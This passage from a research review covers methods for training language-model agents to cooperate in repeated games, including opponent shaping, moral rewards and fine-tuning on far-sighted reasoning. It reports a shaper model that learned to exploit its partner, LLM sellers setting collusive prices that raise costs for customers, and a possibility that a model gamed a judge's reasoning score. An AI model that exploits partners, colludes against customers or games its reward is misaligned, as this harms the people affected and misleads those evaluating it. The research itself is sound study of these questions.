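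The method has also not transferred easily to another model family. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with Qwen's settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. They did not adjust the settings for Olmo, so the failure suggests that Qwen's settings don't carry over but leaves open whether the method can work on other models.

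### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

Opponent shaping does not always lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues used their method, ShapeLLM, to train one Gemma 2 2B model, the shaper, against another that was a naive learner.

The two models played five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each. The naive learner updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after all five episodes, with the total payoff as its reward. Its training therefore reflected how its behavior affected what the other model learned.

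In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often early in training, then cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so it failed even to maximize its own payoff. When the researchers gave a naive learner extra information about past outcomes but trained it in the ordinary way, both players still ended up defecting, so the extra information alone did not produce the exploitation.

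The same method led to cooperation when cooperation benefited the shaper. In one version, mutual cooperation earned the shaper 6 points instead of 3, while its partner's payoffs stayed the same. The shaper then earned 5.88 points and the partner 2.86, close to what they would earn by always cooperating. In a stag hunt, where 90% of naive pairs settled on the safe but less valuable option, pairs with a shaper consistently reached the better outcome.

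But rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs failed, much as it did in Trust-and-Split. The shaper cooperated and its partner defected, which still earned the shaper 4 points. With the 6-point bonus for mutual cooperation, the shaper received nothing when its partner defected on it, so it had much more reason to change the partner's behavior.

Who does the shaping may partly explain why ShapeLLM and Advantage Alignment had different results. Garcia Segura and colleagues let only one player shape the other. When both players can do so, neither can easily take advantage of a partner that keeps adapting to its demands.

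### Cooperation from a wider range of partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) produced this mutual pressure with ordinary self-interested RL. The study trained small sequence models, which process past events much as language models process text, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperation. The learner's input did not identify which kind of partner it faced.

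The learners became cooperative, but they ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the learners who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one. First, varied partners teach an agent to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game. Second, an agent that adapts is open to extortion, because a partner can pressure it into cooperating on unfair terms. Third, when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

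Piche and colleagues' results suggest that the partners have to differ substantially from one another. Their agents also met different partners in about half their games, but still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term. Those partners were earlier versions of the same model, which was becoming greedy, so they probably varied much less than random strategies would. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large models, but they tested only small ones trained for this game.

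### Larger models, private payoffs and groups

In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained somewhat larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, with a method based on the same idea as LOLA. The method adds a correction to each update for how the agent's behavior will change its partner's learning, using an approximation that takes little enough compute to be practical for language models.

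Wang and colleagues trained models on two games, neither of which is a social dilemma. In one, a speaker helps a listener identify an object and both receive the same reward. In the other, one player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word, so one player's gain is the other's loss. After training on both, Qwen3-14B averaged 64.3 in seven new games, compared with 62.1 after ordinary RL. Llama averaged 60.1, compared with 56.7 after ordinary RL. Wang and colleagues chose the seven games because players in them try to maximize their own payoffs, so the higher scores are evidence of better strategic play but not of more cooperation.

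Another difficulty is that companies may not want to share their agents' rewards. This matters most when agents with different owners keep learning from each other after release. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies this problem in two-player games.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a program learn the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, including some that could see their opponents' parameters. But while the program was learning the rule, agents that played copies of themselves received credit for the average of both payoffs, so the cooperation in those games did not come from self-interest alone. The agents were also small networks,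 not language models.

Groups may be harder still. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the Advantage Alignment formula for more than two players, credited to Duque and colleagues. It adds up the other players' advantages, and the agent's own past advantages have the same effect on how it treats each of them. If one partner has treated the agent well and another has exploited it, the formula does not lead it to reward the first and punish the second, much as a player in the public goods game can't withhold contributions from the free-rider alone.

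## Training models on moral goals and far-sighted reasoning

Advantage Alignment keeps an agent's selfish goal and makes its training account for how the partner learns. Developers can also change the goal, by training a model to follow a moral principle, or change how the model reasons about the future. *SODE* (2026), a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reports that instruction-tuned models can stay so cooperative that they are easy to exploit, while reasoning models may give up lasting cooperation for short-term gains. Training should therefore do more than raise the cooperation rate. The new behaviour should also carry over to other games, respond to payoffs and withstand defectors, without damaging the model's general abilities.

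### Moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used RL to train Gemma 2 2B on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Instead of learning a reward from people's ratings, they wrote two moral principles directly into it. One comes from deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules. The rule here is not to defect against a partner who has just cooperated, and the model loses ξ points for breaking it:

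Rule-based reward = −ξ if the model defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise

The other comes from utilitarianism, which judges actions by total welfare:

Utilitarian reward = the model's payoff + the partner's payoff

Adding the model's own payoff to the rule-based reward combines self-interest with morality. The table shows how each reward for the current round changes when the model defects instead of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

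| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | +1 | +1 |
| Rule-based | −ξ | 0 |
| Own payoff and rule | 1 − ξ | +1 |
| Utilitarian | −1 | −1 |

The utilitarian reward favors cooperation even with a partner who keeps defecting. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the same sum of payoffs lost heavily to defectors. The rule-based reward favors neither action after the partner defects, since both score zero. If ξ is above 1, the mixture favors the same choices as tit-for-tat.

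The trained models behaved roughly as the table suggests. The utilitarian model always cooperated, while the rule-based model mostly defected in response to defection. The rule allows this but doesn't reward it, so the tendency probably came from the model's earlier training or from chance during RL.

Tennant and colleagues trained models against a program playing tit-for-tat and, in other runs, against a second language model that was also learning. They also trained a model on its own payoff until it learned a selfish strategy, then switched to a moral reward. The model unlearned the selfish strategy, which suggests that developers could correct such an agent without starting again from the original model.

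Some of the learned strategies carried over to four other two-player games, including the stag hunt and a version of the battle of the sexes. But a model that always picks the action it learned to call cooperative will do well in any game where that action gives the highest total, even if it ignores the payoffs. Swapping the action labels or reordering the payoffs changed the models' behaviour, though neither should matter to a model that has learned a moral principle. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the training and test games are too similar, and the training too long, to establish that the model generalizes.

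Later work has tried to make the reward depend less on individual actions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, propose combining hand-written moral rewards with learned reward models. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains three models on the prisoner's dilemma and rewards their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each answer from 0 to 4, based partly on whether the written reasoning follows a moral rule and supports the chosen action. Each trained model's reward is its payoff in the game plus a multiple of this score.

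This could help a model apply a principle in situations that a rule about single moves doesn't cover. It also makes the result depend on the judge, whose scores the researchers did not check against people's moral judgements. A model might learn to write text that scores well without making more reliable choices.

### Learning from a moral utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. They wrote a utility function (a formula that scores each strategy) and used it to calculate the best strategy for many versions of a game. They then trained GPT-4o to reproduce the calculations and the answers.

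The formula compares two situations. In one, the player faces the partner it expects. In the other, the partner uses the player's own strategy:

Utility = (1 − κ) × expected payoff against the expected partner + κ × expected payoff against a partner using the same strategy

A player with κ = 0 is purely self-interested. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for the moral agent, giving equal weight to self-interest and to what would happen if others acted likewise. The second consideration comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. At κ = 1, a player would choose as if it always faced a copy of itself, as in Hofstadter's superrationality. The moral agent is not an altruist, because the formula does not include the partner's payoff.

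The training game is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to have either role. For example, the players might get 81 each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. Based on an experiment with people, the researchers assumed that partners cooperate 33% of the time when they move first, 28% after seeing cooperation and 11% after seeing defection.

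When moving first, a self-interested player cooperates because it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or 47.2 points, from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting. When moving second, it defects even if the first player cooperated, because defecting earns 90 points and cooperating earns 81. If everyone played this way, each player would get 34 points when moving first and 90 when moving second, an average of 62, compared with 81 if everyone returned cooperation. With κ = 0.5, the moral agent returns cooperation because doing so has a utility of 65.3, compared with 56.6 for exploiting it.

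Each agent learned from 400 such examples, all with different payoffs. In 80% of them, the researchers chose payoffs that made the target agent's best strategy different from that of other types, such as an altruist or a player who dislikes inequality. They then tested the agents on six versions of the training game and on two games not in the training data, the ultimatum game and a trust game in which the second player can return part of an investment or keep it all. The table gives the percentage of decisions.

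| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Cooperates after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Accepts an unequal split in the ultimatum game | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

Self-interested training had the clearest effect, since the model stopped returning cooperation altogether. GPT-4o already returned cooperation almost every time, so moral training did not make it more cooperative. The study therefore doesn't show that this method can make a defecting model cooperate. That result would be more useful for recent models, which Tewolde and colleagues found consistently defect in one-shot games. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated.

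The moral agent did respond to payoffs in one version of the training game, where it returned cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original GPT-4o. In this version, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 90 and the cooperator 10, an average of 50. Players who take both roles equally often would therefore all be better off under a rule of exploiting cooperation than under a rule of always returning it.

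It failed to make a similar adjustment when mutual cooperation paid 55. Given the agent's stated beliefs about its partners, exploiting cooperation had a utility of about 58, compared with 53 for returning it, but the agent always returned it. The self-interested agent made a larger mistake by always cooperating when it moved first, although under the beliefs used in training this was the best choice in only one of the six versions. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set included too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

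The results are weaker still in the new games, where training clearly changed behaviour, but often not towards the choices that maximise the agent's utility function. A self-interested player should never return money in a one-shot trust game, yet the self-interested agent did so more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, accepting an unequal split always earns more than rejecting it, and neither agent's utility function gives any reason to reject. Yet both agents rejected about half the offers, far more than GPT-4o had before training. The self-interested agent rejected every offer of 15 points when rejection earned 10.

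Fine-tuning worked better than describing the preferences in a prompt. GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates whether the prompt described it as self-interested or moral, and its choices depended only weakly on the payoffs. The prompts included no formula for the preferences, so more detailed instructions might have worked better.

### Prices and self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents outside simple games, in a simulation where two sellers set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit costs the sellers 1. If each seller maximizes its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.93, but each could then earn more by undercutting the other. If the sellers cooperate, their customers pay more.

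The researchers used one prompt that stressed long-run profit and another that encouraged exploring lower prices. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of each run.

| Sellers | Long-run profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Self-interested agent against moral agent | 1.66 and 1.68 | 1.48 and 1.49 |

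Lu and colleagues describe the moral agents' low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula predicts higher prices. It includes only the sellers' profits, so a seller who asks what would happen if its rival set the same price should want a higher price than a self-interested seller does. With κ = 0.5, two such sellers in a single round would settle at about 1.71. The low prices are good for customers, but they seem to be a side effect of the training rather than an application of the moral principle.

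When a moral agent faced a self-interested one, it charged slightly more and so would have sold less. At the average prices under the long-run prompt, the self-interested seller would earn about 30.5 per round and the moral seller 28.5. Both would earn more than the 22.3 they would each get if both charged 1.47, so the moral agent was at a small disadvantage but not badly exploited. The researchers ran each pairing only two or three times and did not include a rival that always undercut.

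The other test involved self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or hit a larger number of pedestrians. All three agents answered that saving more lives was the moral choice. They differed in how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a car that would sacrifice them and another passenger. The self-interested agent averaged 20 if the other passenger was a family member and 87.5 if it was a coworker, while the moral agent averaged 66 and 67.

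The self-interested agent's answers fit poorly with the researchers' interpretation that it was responding to its personal stakes. The agent would be a passenger in both cases, so if it were concerned with its own survival, it would want a car that protected passengers. Yet its willingness to buy one was 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker. The moral agent's consistency is weak evidence of a learned principle, since the original GPT-4o gave similar answers, 66 and 71.

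Lu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model answered short factual questions about as accurately as before and did better on tests of social bias, resistance to harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. It is unclear why 400 worked examples of a game would improve safety. The tests don't cover harder reasoning or programming.

### Fine-tuning on far-sighted reasoning

A self-interested player can have good reason to cooperate when a game is likely to continue, so another way to encourage cooperation is to train a model to think further ahead. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues noticed that models used more far-sighted language in settings with steady cooperation. When models could see 80 past rounds, their reasoning in those settings scored 0.50 on a measure of far-sighted versus backward-looking wording, compared with 0.34 in settings where a longer history reduced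 cooperation. To test whether the reasoning caused the cooperation, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of far-sighted reasoning.

The examples came from six models playing the three-player public goods game. The researchers first kept only examples whose reasoning contained words such as "future", "long-term" and "mutual benefit". They then used Llama 3.3 70B to score 12,000 of these for far-sightedness, logical coherence and attention to the actual history. Removing low-scoring examples and near-duplicates left 1,843, and the researchers used 1,751 of them for training. They trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

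The trained model then played copies of itself. The table gives cooperation rates with 80 visible rounds, in percent.

| Game | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| Public goods game | 50.3 | 99.9 | 49.6 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 | 65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 | 79.3 |

Three of the four games were absent from the training data, so cooperation transferred more consistently here than with the moral methods. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary SFT worsened the average decline in cooperation with a longer history, which suggests that the content of the examples matters a great deal.

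It is less certain what transferred, because 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. The model could have learned to reason about the future, to cooperate, or to write far-sighted phrases and then cooperate. The researchers did not select examples by the action chosen, but their selection still favored cooperation, since a player who writes about "mutual benefit" is likely to cooperate.

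The traveler's dilemma results rule out the simplest habit, which is always answering A0. The cooperative action was always labeled A0 in the training examples, and it has the same label in the trust game. But in the traveler's dilemma, A0 is the lowest number and the cooperative choice is A3, so a model that always answered A0 would have done very badly. A general habit of finding and choosing the cooperative option would still explain the results in all four games.

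The trained model did not cooperate unconditionally in the traveler's dilemma. When it could see 5, 20 or 40 past rounds, average cooperation was between 74% and 86%, and in one or two of every eight runs the copies playing each other named lower and lower numbers. They may have been responding to each other's undercutting, since a model that cooperated purely out of habit would have kept naming high numbers. These runs also show that the training doesn't always restore cooperation once it has broken down.

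The stated chance of another round was 99% in every game. Lowering it would show more clearly whether a model cooperates out of foresight or habit. At 10%, the threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that reasons about the future should cooperate much less, while one with a cooperative habit would hardly change. Training another copy of the model on equally cooperative examples without the far-sighted reasoning would also show how much the reasoning adds.

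The fine-tuned model kept most of its general ability. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 35.4%, and its scores on factual questions and on one programming test fell by less than a point. Its score on a second programming test fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, but the original model solved so few of those problems that the test could hardly detect any damage.

### Transfer and protection against defectors

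The table compares the three methods on the four questions.

| | Moral rewards | Moral utility function | Far-sighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
| Transfer to new games | Partial, and sensitive to labels and order | Behaviour changes, often against the formula | Strong in three games |
| Response to payoffs | Doubtful | Partial | Not established |
| Response to defectors | Utilitarian model cooperates, rule-based model mostly retaliates | Mostly defects after seeing defection | No test against a steady defector |
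| General ability | Not established | Factual accuracy about the same | Little change |

The method with the best transfer therefore has the least evidence on whether opponents can exploit the resulting model. A model that always cooperates in self-play could be playing tit-for-tat, or it could be one that any opponent can exploit. Pairing the fine-tuned Mistral with a program that always defects would be a simple test of which it resembles.

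According to earlier research cited by Backmann and colleagues, moral training can make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. Whether it does depends on how the chosen moral principle applies to defectors. The utilitarian reward favors cooperating with a defector, while the deontological rule forbids defecting only against partners who have cooperated.

Lu and colleagues' formula also allows retaliation. If everyone cooperated first and then returned cooperation, nobody would ever face a defection. The strategy's response to defection therefore doesn't affect the outcome when everyone follows it, so only self-interest determines that response. This fits the moral agent's low rate of cooperation after a defection, though GPT-4o's rate was already low before training. The formula protects a player who moves first less, since the moral agent cooperated 98% of the time in that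 role and had no later round in which to respond.

The models trained in these studies also differ from those companies now use. Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was already highly cooperative. A model that has learned to find the dominant action through extensive reasoning training may need more than a few hundred examples to change its choices, or it may learn the intended principle more accurately because it calculates better. Repeating Lu and colleagues' training on o3-mini or a newer reasoning model, which would start out defecting almost every time, would help tell which happens.
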